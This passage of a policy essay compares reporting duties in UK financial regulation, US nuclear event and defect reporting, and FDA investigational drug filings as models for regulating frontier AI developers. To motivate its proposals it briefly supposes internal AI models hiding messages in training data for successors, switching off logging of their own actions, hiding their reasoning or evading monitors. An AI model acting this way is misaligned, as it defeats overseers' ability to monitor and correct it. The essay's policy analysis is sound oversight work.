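Prudential, a British insurer, kept a planned takeover from the FSA because it feared a leak. In early 2010 it was negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion. It planned to pay partly with the largest sale of new shares to existing shareholders in British history. Its directors thought that a leak was the main risk to the deal and that it might come from the FSA.

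On February 12, two Prudential directors, including the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, met FSA supervisors for an annual discussion of the group's strategy. The supervisors asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital, but the directors did not mention the bid. Prudential told the FSA about it on February 27, a few hours after the story reached the press.

The FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) put the start of the breach at February 11 at the latest, so Prudential went at least 16 days without telling the regulator. The FSA fined Prudential's main British insurance company £16 million under Principle 11. It also fined the parent company under the stock market's listing rules, bringing the group's total to £30 million, and publicly censured Thiam.

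Prudential argued that Principle 11 was so broad that the FSA had to interpret it narrowly, so that firms could predict whether they were breaking it. The guidance referred to telling the FSA before making commitments, and Prudential said it had made none. It also argued that the deal had been only a possibility until the leak. The FSA answered that its guidance only gave examples of the duty, and that the size of a deal's consequences mattered as much as its likelihood.

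Prudential also said that the FSA had not seemed concerned that it wasn't told about an earlier bid for AIA, in 2009. The FSA replied that Prudential had told it at the time that there was no such bid, and that the FSA learned the details only in late 2011.

The FSA accepted that Prudential had not broken the rule deliberately or recklessly. Prudential took the case to a tribunal but withdrew before a ruling, so no judge decided whether its argument about vagueness was right.

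### Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, 2017

In August 2014, New York's Department of Financial Services announced that the Japanese bank had pressed its consultants, PwC, to water down a report on its breaches of US sanctions. The bank's managers concluded that there was a serious risk of further action against it. In September, the New York officials told the bank's lawyers that a quick settlement would avoid an investigation, and in November the bank agreed to pay $315 million. It told the PRA less than an hour after New York had published the settlement, about three months after recognising the risk.

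The bank's securities company in London had known since early October that the case might affect its chair. On October 21 it met the PRA to discuss who would succeed that chair, and did not mention the New York case. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2017) also describes how the bank's London compliance staff alerted the PRA to a *New York Times* article about the new settlement talks. Head office in Tokyo had not told them the talks were real.

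The bank had believed that New York's rules on confidential supervisory information were especially strict, and disclosing such information without permission risked a large fine. This was a weak excuse for not telling the PRA, because the bank never asked New York for permission to do so, even though it had asked for and received permission to tell its Japanese regulators and some American ones.

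The PRA fined the bank £17.85 million and the securities company £8.925 million, after discounts for early settlement. The bank's fine also covered its poor handling of information within the group. The PRA (2018) later fined two people, including the securities company's former chair, Akira Kamiya, who had to pay £22,700.

This case is better evidence for a general duty than the Goldman case. A rule requiring firms to report any new investigation by a foreign regulator might not have applied, because New York had offered not to open one. Fundamental Rule 7 applied because the bank itself had recognised a serious risk.

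### The Bank of London, 2026

In the most important recent case, the Bank of London actively deceived the PRA. The bank received its licence in October 2021, with restrictions until it had enough capital. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2026), it persuaded the PRA to lift those restrictions in February 2023 by saying that the money was in place, although £20.5 million of it arrived weeks later. When the PRA asked for a bank statement, the bank sent statements from its lawyers' client account, one of which was forged. Mishcon de Reya's *PRA fines The Bank of London for failing to act with integrity* adds that the bank's leaders did not tell regulators about crisis talks in 2024 to prepare for insolvency.

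The PRA (2026) considered a fine of £12 million appropriate for the bank and its parent, but cut it to £2 million because the full amount would have caused them serious financial hardship. AI regulators might have to reduce fines for start-ups for the same reason, though the largest developers could afford far bigger fines.

A duty to be open will not stop a firm that is willing to forge documents, and we can't tell from the earlier fines how often firms stay silent. Goldman, Prudential and the Japanese bank each told their British regulator only when the news was public or about to spread. A worrying result inside an AI company might never become public, so a general duty would need support from examiners or whistleblowers.

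### A general duty for AI developers

The main reason to give AI developers a similar duty is that new kinds of event may appear faster than officials can list them. Suppose a law requires developers to report stolen model weights, serious injuries and models that escape the company's control. A company discovers that an internal model has been hiding messages in training data for its successors to read. Nothing has been stolen, nobody has been hurt, and the model is still running where it should be, so the law doesn't require a report. Any competent regulator would want to know about the messages, and a general duty would require the company to report them.

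Research automation may also advance without any single event to report. Over several months, a research team might go from checking every change AI makes to the team's code to checking one in fifty. ARI's deadline for reporting a "material" change would then have no obvious starting point. Under a general duty, the company would have to tell the regulator once the overall change was large enough that the regulator would expect to hear of it.

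The British guidance on timing would also be useful here. A company that planned to let AI systems choose its experiments would have to discuss the plan with the regulator before committing to it. It could not wait until it was sure the system would work, because under the FSA's reasoning in the Prudential case, the consequences matter as much as the likelihood.

Britain uses lists of reportable events as well as the general duty, and an AI law could do the same. Deadlines for the obvious emergencies would leave companies less room to argue about timing, while the general duty would cover events that nobody had foreseen.

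### Vagueness and fair notice

Prudential's complaint about vagueness would be more convincing from an AI company. Prudential accepted that the FSA would expect to hear about a takeover of this size, and disputed only the timing. AI researchers often disagree about whether a result is dangerous at all, so an AI company would find it harder to judge what a regulator would "reasonably expect" to be told.

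Allen & Overy's *FCA Principle 11* describes financial firms' surprise when the FCA said that Principle 11 had always required them to report breaches of competition law. The FCA's handbook has had a specific rule on this since August 2015. Principle 11 may have covered these breaches before then, but some firms had not realised it.

Guidance can deal with much of this problem. An AI regulator could publish examples and numerical thresholds before bringing its first case, and revise them as it learned. It could also adopt two limits that the FSA accepted in the Prudential case. The FSA said it would be wrong to punish a firm for conduct that the FSA's own guidance suggested was acceptable, and that a firm was liable only if it should reasonably have realised that it had to disclose.

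Precedent takes longer to build. When the FSA fined Prudential, it admitted that it had no comparable earlier decision. Milbank's *FSA Fines Prudential and Publicly Censures its CEO* (2013) notes that previous cases under Principle 11 had tended to involve small brokers or advisers who had filed incorrect reports. Firms now have more examples to learn from, but none of the four cases described here ended in a tribunal ruling. They show how the regulators interpret their own rules, which a court might read differently. An AI regulator would start with no past cases, so in its first few years it might reasonably fine companies only for deliberate silence and respond to honest mistakes with clearer guidance.

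### Defensive over-reporting

A company that can be punished for failing to report but not for over-reporting has a reason to report everything. Officials might then miss an important notice. Enforcement cases are little help in judging how serious this problem is, because regulators do not fine firms for reporting too much.

Thresholds reduce the number of trivial notices, and a firm can easily find out by phone whether its supervisor wants to know more. The FCA also makes firms responsible for communicating each matter clearly, which should discourage them from burying bad news in paperwork. The FCA does not seem to think it hears too much about harm to customers. GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification* reports that the 2026 changes widened the circumstances in which firms must consider telling the FCA.

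Software may help a regulator read the reports. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* describes the FCA's plan to automate more of its supervisory work with AI and to intervene faster when it finds potential problems. An AI regulator might hesitate to let a company's own model sort the reports about that company. But it would oversee only a handful of frontier developers, so a small expert staff could probably read every notice. Guidance cannot replace that staff, because someone has to recognise which of two similar technical reports is alarming.

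### Dependence on a long relationship

The hardest objection to answer is that Principle 11 works because firms and supervisors already know each other. The FSA told Prudential that the duty to disclose belonged in the context of "on-going dialogue and continuous contact". According to the FCA Handbook, the FCA prefers to get information through a cooperative relationship and uses its legal powers when that will not work. A compliance officer who is unsure whether something matters can ring the firm's usual supervisor. AI developers do not yet have a regulator that plays this role.

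The Bank of London case answers part of the objection, since the PRA held a new bank to the same duty as an old one. But the PRA had already written to the bank about how much capital it needed, and later specified which documents would prove that it had the money. The case also involved forgery, which is easy to recognize as reportable, so it does not show whether a newcomer could work out what to report when the answer was unclear.

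Companies also need to trust the regulator. The FSA called Prudential's fear of a leak unwarranted, but that fear still affected when Prudential told it about the takeover bid. An AI company might worry more about leaks, because a takeover bid soon becomes public anyway, while a better training method could stay valuable for as long as it stayed secret. A new agency would need years to show that it kept its promises of confidentiality. Until then, companies would probably interpret a general duty as narrowly as they could. For dangers that officials can already describe, a list with fixed reporting deadlines would leave companies less room for interpretation.

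## The case for timed event and defect reports, as in nuclear power

American nuclear plants send the NRC event reports under such a list. They and their suppliers also file defect reports when they find a fault in a component or service that could create a substantial safety hazard, even if it has done no harm. In Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.72 covers urgent notices, section 50.73 covers the written reports that follow, Part 21 covers defects and section 50.9 covers accuracy. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, but the agency does not expect to finish the changes to these reporting rules until 2027.

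### Notices within hours

The NRC's first rule on immediate reporting dates from 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC told plants to call its operations centre on a dedicated telephone line, which a duty officer answers at any hour. The current text, in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sorts events by how soon the NRC must hear of them:

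| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| One hour after declaring an emergency | A fire damages safety equipment, and the plant declares one of the emergency classes in its emergency plan |
| One hour | Operators depart from the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, because they must do so to protect the public |
| Four hours | The protection system unexpectedly shuts down a running reactor |
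| Eight hours | An ambulance takes a radioactively contaminated worker to hospital |

In an emergency, the plant calls state or local officials first and the NRC immediately afterwards. In all but the lowest class of emergency, it must also start an automatic feed of plant data to the NRC within an hour.

Many of the triggers do not depend on harm. A plant must report within eight hours any condition that could have prevented it from shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat, controlling a radioactive release or limiting the consequences of an accident. This covers near misses, although a single failed part does not count if a backup in the same system was working. A plant must also tell the NRC within four hours if it plans a news release about a safety matter or tells another government agency about one.

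The first call can be short, but the plant must keep the NRC informed while the event continues. It must immediately report any worsening and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so operators cannot wait for an explanation before calling.

### The written report

The explanation is due within 60 days of discovery. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires enough detail for an expert unfamiliar with the plant to follow what happened. The explanation must describe the plant's condition beforehand, the sequence of events and how the operator discovered each failure. It must give the cause of every equipment failure or human error, if known, and the make and model of each part that failed. It must also assess how serious the event was, including which other equipment could have done the same job, and describe what the operator will do to prevent a repeat. It must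 mention similar events at the same plant and name somebody who can answer questions.

Plants file these reports for some events that need no urgent call. One example is running the plant in a way that its technical specifications prohibit. Another is a single cause that disables two supposedly independent backups. Plants must also report events they discover late, if they happened within the previous three years.

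### Defects and suppliers

Part 21, which NRC's *Reporting Requirements* lists as "Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance", also covers companies that have no nuclear licence. A manufacturer that sells safety-related pumps to a plant must report a dangerous defect in them, even if no pump has failed. The rule sets a deadline for each step:

1. The company has 60 days from discovering a suspected defect to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by the end of the 60 days.
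2. Staff who conclude that the defect is reportable must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days.
3. The NRC must receive a first notice within two days of the officer hearing about the defect, and a written one within 30 days.

If a supplier concludes that it doesn't know enough about how its customers use a part to judge the danger, it must tell them within five working days so that they can do the evaluation.

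A director or responsible officer who knowingly and consciously fails to notify the NRC of a defect can be personally liable for a civil penalty. An officer who never heard about the defect would have a good defence, which is why Part 21 also requires procedures for passing the information up to directors and responsible officers. Goldman Sachs needed a similar procedure for its Wells notice.

Part 21 is slow, however. A company that uses all the time available can take more than two months to send its first notice of a defect, although the interim report would alert the NRC sooner. The 60 days start only when the company completes the document that first identifies the problem, so a company that is slow to write it gets extra time.

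Three Mile Island shows why suppliers matter. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Early the next year, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. It still had not done so in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, made much the same mistake. Part 21 already required suppliers to report defects, so such a duty is not enough if warnings stay inside the company.

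### Complete and accurate information

Under 50.9, the information a plant gives the NRC and the records the rules require it to keep must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A plant can break this rule with literally true statements if it leaves out something important, as the NRC later found the owner of Davis-Besse had done.

The NRC does not rely on its list alone. The second half of 50.9 adds a narrower version of the British general duty. A plant that identifies information with significant implications for public health and safety must notify the NRC within two working days, unless another rule already requires a report. The plant breaks this rule only if it fails to report information whose significance it has itself recognised, a condition that the FCA's Principle 11 does not include.

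### What the public can read

The NRC posts urgent notices online, grouped by working day, on pages such as its *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025). It also publishes the written event reports and most defect reports, so an engineer at one plant can look up how a particular valve failed at another. The main exception is detailed information about how a plant protects itself against attack, which the law bars the NRC from releasing. Plants report security events under a separate rule. Manufacturers can also ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets from an otherwise public report.

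A more candid exchange takes place within the industry. After Three Mile Island, the companies that run American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO has sent a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other plants, to watch people work and compare their work with the best practice elsewhere. The team's report and the plant's overall grade go to the company's executives and remain confidential. Executives also learn one another's grades, and a plant's grade can affect its insurance premiums. NRC staff can read the reports, but INPO keeps control of them. This arrangement led to the *Critical Mass* court case over the secrecy of voluntary submissions.

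INPO can be blunt because it does not publish its criticism and cannot fine anyone. Its members also have a strong reason to want one another to improve, since an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers might share that interest, but they compete more directly than electricity companies do. An engineer on loan from one laboratory could learn a great deal from two weeks among a rival's researchers, so an AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent staff, with limits on where they could work next.

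### Resident inspectors

The NRC stations inspectors at plants, where they watch the control room, sit in on planning meetings and read the plant's internal log of problems, most of which are too small to report. If they find a problem that the plant should have reported, they can ask why it did not. They are also the first NRC staff on the scene when something goes wrong.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) suggests 250 square feet of office space for resident inspectors and requires plants to give them immediate and unfettered access. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. A resident inspector can walk over and look at a pump, while a bank supervisor usually sees a risk after somebody has described it in a document.

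An inspector would see less by walking around an AI company than a nuclear plant, so the equivalent would be read access to the incident tracker, the monitoring alerts and the record of who approved changes to training code. The inspector could then check whether the company had left anything out of its reports.

### How the rules are changing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, on May 23, 2025. The first major change to reactor rules under the order came in October 2026. It lets licence applicants use safety evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already authorised (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). A separate set of rules for new reactors, Part 53, came out in March 2026 and has its own section on urgent notices, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*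 (eCFR).

The changes to event and defect reports are part of a larger proposal from September 2026. The NRC wants to update the requirements for nonemergency events, clarify those for defects and reduce routine reporting, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. Executive Order 14300 also requires changes to how the NRC inspects reactors, and *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (American Nuclear Society) describes the overhaul that staff have proposed.

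Pressure to cut the urgent notices began before the order. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, petitioned the NRC to abolish all of them except those for emergencies. NRC staff favoured a narrower change, dropping notices only for events that were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or would become known to the agency in other ways. In comments on the petition, summarised by the NRC (2021), several people in the industry said they learned mainly from sources such as the written reports.

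Those comments help distinguish the purposes of the two reports. Other plants can wait for the 60-day report to learn about a faulty valve. The urgent notice is for officials who may have to act, and it is worth the trouble only for events that might require them to.

### Short clocks for AI developers

The pairing of a quick notice with a later analysis would be the easiest part of the system to borrow. Suppose staff at an AI company find that an internal model has switched off the logging of its own actions, and they do not know why or what it did next. Under a rule like 50.72, the company would report what it knew to the regulator that day. Some weeks later, it would explain the cause, identify which other safeguards had still been working, and list any similar episodes. With a single deadline, the regulator would have to choose between an early report full of guesses and a careful one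 that arrived after the model had been running unwatched for a month.

A deadline in hours also requires a regulator that can act on a report as soon as it arrives. An AI regulator might need to warn other developers that use the same monitoring software, or the owner of a computer system that a model has broken into. It would need technical staff on call at night and a list of people to contact. A government unwilling to pay for this could reasonably require notice by the next working day instead.

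Duties on suppliers would fill a gap in the AI proposals described so far, which mostly put the burden on the developer. Developers depend on cloud companies, data contractors and makers of security tools. Under a rule like Part 21, a cloud company that found a flaw exposing its customers' model weights would have to report it, even if nobody had used the flaw to steal them. Developers are also suppliers. If one company's coding agent wrote flawed safety tests, every laboratory that used the agent for research could have the same hidden problem, and the agent's developer might be the first to notice.

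The 60 days for evaluating a defect would be too long, though. A company that used a model internally for six weeks before release could discover a suspected flaw on the first day and release the model before the evaluation was due. A week or two, with an interim report if the answer was still unclear, would be more useful. Executives who fear personal liability might discourage staff from putting suspicions in writing, so the evaluation period should start when an employee first raises the problem.

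Event reports seem less suited to gradual research automation, but the nuclear rules offer a way round this, because operating a plant outside its technical specifications is itself reportable. If a developer had a binding duty to have people check at least one in five AI-written changes to code that affects training, it would have to report as soon as it fell below that level. Someone would first have to set the limit and give it legal force. The safety frameworks in ARI's blueprint could do this if they contained numerical limits.

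### Comparisons with other industries

Research on reporting systems more generally also supports borrowing from nuclear power. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines the systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares them by purpose, who reports to whom, the kind of incident and how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory or anonymous, and what happens after a report.

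Wei and Heim's most important finding for AI is that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people confess mistakes more readily to someone who cannot punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is their gold standard for voluntary reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, has NASA run it, and NASA can promise anonymity because it does not regulate airlines. Regulators generally run the compulsory systems for companies. They may have a reason not to look for incidents that would make them look bad, which is another argument for a second channel. The nuclear industry divides the work in roughly this way. The NRC enforces compulsory reports and INPO handles candid criticism.

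Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, because each sees only part of what happened. They cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, in which air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports in the government's database and added information to another 7%. Internal AI models would have fewer witnesses, mainly employees, contractors and cloud companies. Wei and Heim's paper does not cover whistleblowing or attacks on AI systems, such as theft of model weights, so a regulator would need other advice on these two subjects, which are among those it would most want to hear about.

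Hatz (2025) is more cautious about the comparison with nuclear technology in particular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* is a broader review, covering 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature is about weapons, treaties and the early atomic age. The works on domestic safety regulation are relatively new, and Hatz describes them as "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. One of them recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents.

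Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even though the technologies differ, because it gives people concepts to think with, helps them recognize approaches that would fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Critics in the same literature point out that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, changes faster and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz's review is fairly weak support for copying 50.72, since it surveys what scholars have argued and none of its conclusions depends on evidence that nuclear-style reports would prevent an AI accident.

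### Decades of reactor experience

The obvious objection is that the NRC knew what to list. Commercial reactors had been running in the United States for more than 20 years before the 1980 rule. They come in a few basic designs, and engineers understand what must never fail in any of them. The triggers also depend on earlier work. A plant needs a safety analysis before it can identify an "unanalyzed condition", one of the eight-hour triggers, and it needs technical specifications before it can report exceeding them. A list for AI written today would probably include harmless events and omit some dangerous ones.

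The NRC's first attempts were imperfect too. It established its present nonemergency reporting criteria in 1983 and later amended them. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports on events of little or no safety significance and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. After four decades, the agency and the industry still disagree about which urgent notices are worth having. An AI regulator could start with a short list of what must be reported and commit to revising it every year.

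It could also borrow the triggers that depend least on experience. Nuclear plants must report whenever reactor cooling could have failed, even if engineers had not foreseen the cause. A similar rule for AI might name a few functions that must keep working: stopping a running model, recording what it does, keeping its weights inside the company and letting people reject changes to its successors. Anything that could have disabled one of these functions would be reportable. The model that switched off its own logging would be covered because it disabled recording, even if nobody had listed that behaviour. Companies would still argue over borderline cases, as they already can over the incident definitions in the first state AI laws. If developers also had to prepare the safety cases that Delaney and colleagues propose, behaviour that the safety case had not considered could be treated as AI's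 equivalent of an "unanalyzed condition".

Reportable events are harder to detect in AI development than in a nuclear plant. When a reactor shuts itself down, everyone in the control room knows within seconds, and instruments record the time. No alarm sounds when a model hides its reasoning, so the time limit for reporting may not start to run for months, or ever. Reporting rules would therefore have to come with monitoring requirements and inspectors who could test whether the monitoring worked.

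Event and defect reports also come late, because they are required only after a problem occurs or is found. A company about to let AI systems choose its experiments for the first time would have nothing to report, because it would have had no accident, found no defect and broken no limit.

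## The case for filing before testing begins, as in drug development

Before a drug company takes the risk of testing a drug in humans for the first time, it must send the FDA a confidential file called an investigational new drug application (IND). The rules are in Title 21, Part 312 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigational New Drug Application*.

### What the company files

Suppose a company has tested a new painkiller only on rats and dogs, which required no IND. It now wants to give the drug to 40 healthy volunteers in a Phase 1 trial. Phase 1 trials usually have 20 to 80 participants and mainly examine safety and how the body handles the drug. If the trial goes well, Phase 2 will test the drug on up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 on up to several thousand.

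The company's IND must include:

- a plan for the coming year, with the number of people who will take the drug and any severe risks that the animal results suggest;
- a protocol for each trial, covering who can take part, the maximum dose and the tests that will protect participants;
- the animal and laboratory results, with full data from each main toxicology study, and the qualifications of the people who judged the drug reasonably safe to try;
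- the drug's composition and how the company makes it;
- any earlier use in people, including countries that withdrew the drug for safety reasons;
- a brochure for the doctors running the trial, summarising the drug's known effects and possible risks.

The company must also name the people responsible for monitoring the trial and reviewing safety information. A Phase 1 protocol can be fairly short, as long as it is specific about anything critical to safety. The FDA can ask for anything else it needs for its review.

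### Thirty days and the clinical hold

The company does not need the FDA's explicit permission. The IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the FDA says so. The company does need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people in the trial.

The FDA stops the trial by issuing a clinical hold. In Phase 1 it can do so if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors are unqualified, if the brochure is misleading or materially incomplete, or if the IND doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks. In later phases, it can also issue a hold if the trial's design clearly cannot answer its question. The FDA has explained that it leaves the design of Phase 1 studies to the companies.

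FDA officials try to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. They can order it by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. They can also halt a trial already running. The company must then stop recruiting and should take participants off the drug, unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

A company can start a trial if the FDA does not respond to its filing in time, but a trial on hold cannot proceed until the agency lifts the hold. Once the company has answered all the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to reply. If it misses that deadline, the company still has to wait.

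Some trials, mostly studies of emergency treatment in which patients may be unable to consent, cannot begin until the FDA authorises them in writing. The company must file a separate IND for each one.

### Changes and side effects

Suppose the FDA raises no objection to the painkiller trial, the volunteers tolerate the drug well, and the company wants to exceed the maximum dose in its protocol. It must first send the FDA an amendment, as it would before significantly increasing the number of participants or dropping a safety test. It does not have to wait another 30 days, and can go ahead once it has submitted the amendment and the review board has approved the change. If a change removes an immediate hazard, the company can make it at once and tell the FDA afterwards.

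Then one volunteer's liver starts to fail. The doctor must immediately tell the company about any serious adverse event, even one that seems unrelated to the drug, and assess whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The company decides whether the event is reportable based on whether it is serious and unexpected, and whether there is evidence that the drug caused it. The brochure mentioned only raised liver enzymes, so liver failure counts as unexpected.

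Because the reaction is life-threatening, the company must tell the FDA within seven calendar days of first learning of it. For other serious and unexpected reactions, it has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and every doctor testing the drug. The 15-day deadline also covers new animal results that suggest a significant risk to people, and clinically important increases in the rate of a known serious reaction.

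Under the regulation, the 15 days start when the company decides that the information qualifies, although a summary on the FDA's website gives the start as when the company receives it. Under an AI rule, the period should start on receipt, because a developer could otherwise gain time by delaying the decision.

The company has a lot of discretion over what it reports. It cannot overrule a doctor who considers an event serious, but it judges whether the drug was the cause and writes the brochure that determines what counts as unexpected. An AI developer with the same discretion could list "may try to avoid monitoring" among a model's known behaviours. It would then have less to report when the model did so, unless the behaviour was more severe or more frequent than the list suggested.

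The discretion also has a purpose, which the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) describes as getting "relevant and useful safety information". Companies therefore report an individual event only if there is evidence that the drug caused it, which should reduce the defensive over-reporting that a general duty can encourage. Whether companies hand over unfavourable data is a separate question, and the best-known tests of it are the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Avandia.

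Some harms cannot be detected in individual cases. If a few patients in a large trial have heart attacks, their doctors cannot tell whether the drug was responsible, because some patients would have had them anyway. Usually neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the drug. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who compare results for treated and untreated patients during the trial. They can recommend that the company change or stop the trial. The company normally appoints them, and they advise the company rather than the FDA.

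A similar committee could be useful inside an AI company. One model that evades a monitor might be an isolated case, but a committee that saw the logs could notice if each new version did it more often. To be more independent than a drug committee, it would need the right to report directly to the regulator.

Within 60 days of each anniversary of the IND taking effect, the company reports on the progress of its trials. It lists every participant who died and everyone who dropped out in connection with an adverse event, summarises the most frequent and most serious side effects, and gives its plan for the next year. The FDA has proposed replacing this report with an international format, so that companies would not have to write different versions for different countries. The FDA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* estimated the benefits at about $86 million a year. The old format was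 still in the rules in June 2026.

A drug company that files a safety report can still deny that its drug caused the harm. A similar provision for AI developers would ease the fear of lawsuits that Kolt and colleagues warned about.

### What stays secret, and for how long

The FDA cannot reveal that an IND exists unless that is already public. It also keeps the contents of a drug's file secret while the drug is unapproved. The main exception is that the head of the FDA may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a specific issue, for instance at an open meeting of outside advisers. The FDA's promise of secrecy relies largely on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

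Much of the file becomes public when the FDA approves the drug. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists what the public can then see, including a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, reports of adverse reactions with names removed, and correspondence between the company and the FDA. Trial protocols are also available unless they contain trade secrets. The full safety and effectiveness data generally become available later, for example when the FDA could approve a generic version or when the company gives up on the drug. Manufacturing methods and exact formulas normally stay secret.

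Clinical holds remain among the most secret parts of the system. The FDA does not release the safety or efficacy information that justifies them, as Ulrich and Lurie (2025) note in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*, a report from the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest. Outsiders get their information about individual holds from the companies, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*.

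Congress has made part of the process public. A 1997 law created a public register of trials, and a 2007 law required companies to post summary results there, generally within 12 months of finishing the main data collection. The 2007 law does not cover Phase 1 trials, so the public may never learn about the first tests in people, the stage most like a new AI model's first use.

Ulrich and Lurie point out that 1,165 of 2,851 trials reported their results late in the 2022 fiscal year. The FDA sent only 57 preliminary warnings between 2013 and April 2021, even though 90% of the recipients then supplied the missing information, typically within three weeks.

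The other big change concerns complete response letters, in which the FDA explains why it will not approve a drug in its present form. Companies used to decide how much of these letters to reveal. HMP Global Learning Network (2025) cites a 2015 FDA analysis that found companies' public statements left out 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns. When the FDA wanted a new trial, companies failed to mention it 40% of the time.

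In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 of the letters in a public database. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that all of them concerned products the agency later approved, and that most were already public. Later that year the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. Ulrich and Lurie support publication but consider its legal basis unclear, because FDA regulations still forbid the agency to reveal that an unapproved application exists unless its existence is already public.

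Companies now have to assume that investors will compare their statements with the FDA's rejection letters. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that discrepancies could feature in lawsuits and enforcement actions. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes how the biotechnology company Disc published its rejection letter alongside its announcement of the decision. Other companies can also learn from the letters. Craven's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (2026) quotes an expert who calls failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge".

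An AI regulator could likewise keep a developer's evidence secret but publish its own objections, with sensitive details removed. Much of a drug file becomes public when the FDA approves the drug, but an AI file would need a different date because a developer may use a model for research and never release it. The law could require a summary of the rest of the file to be published a fixed time after the filing, or when the developer retires the model.

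### Why file before AI models start work

Filing before testing would let an AI regulator see the plan and the early evidence while it could still influence what the company did. ARI's notice of a material change in research automation could arrive four business days after the company discovered the change. An IND for AI would arrive before the company made the change, and if officials had no objection, the company could go ahead without waiting for a licence.

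The grounds for a clinical hold would also suit AI, where so much is uncertain. The FDA can stop a trial because the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, whereas many bank examiners must now show likely material harm before they criticise a bank's processes. If an AI developer could not say how its new model behaved when it seemed to be unobserved, the regulator could hold the model back until the developer found out.

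The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation of technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that drug companies were largely opaque before the FDA existed, and that the need to comply made them invest in research and documentation. It adds that drug companies have a strong motive to obey because they cannot sell a drug without approval, while large technology companies can treat fines as a budget item. This motive would be weaker for AI models used internally, since a company can profit from a model that speeds up its research without ever selling it, so the regulator would need the power to stop internal use.

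Most people who call for "an FDA for AI" mean approval before release, which demands much more than an IND does. A company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, but can start a trial with only enough evidence that the trial is reasonably safe. Carpenter (2024) doubts that approval regulation, applied simplistically, would suit frontier AI, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. An IND for AI would face a similar problem, because someone would have to decide what corresponds to the first human dose.

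### What would count as the first dose?

An AI developer could plausibly be required to file before the start of a training run, the first internal use of a model, or a grant of new permissions. The comparison between these options is the author's own analysis.

A training run is the easiest filing trigger to define, because companies plan large runs well in advance and know roughly how much computing power they will use. Filing before training would tell the regulator about the biggest models before they existed. But the developer would have little evidence to submit beyond results from smaller models, as if a drug company had to file before its animal tests. The regulator would also miss new uses of old models, and successors efficient enough to stay below the computing threshold, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. A brief notice of large runs might still be worthwhile, because training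 itself can be dangerous if the model learns by acting on real computer systems.

The first internal use is the closest match. By then the developer can test the finished model in an isolated environment, much as a drug company tests a drug on animals, and submit the results before staff give the model real code or access to the internet. For GPT-4, this would have meant filing more than six months before the public launch. Developers might try to describe early use as testing. Drug rules treat any use of a drug in people as an experiment, except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. To prevent this relabeling, an AI rule could similarly cover any use outside an isolated test environment.

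A filing made when a developer first uses a model would describe only the work planned at the time. Staff might first use the model to fix bugs and, six months later, let it choose experiments.

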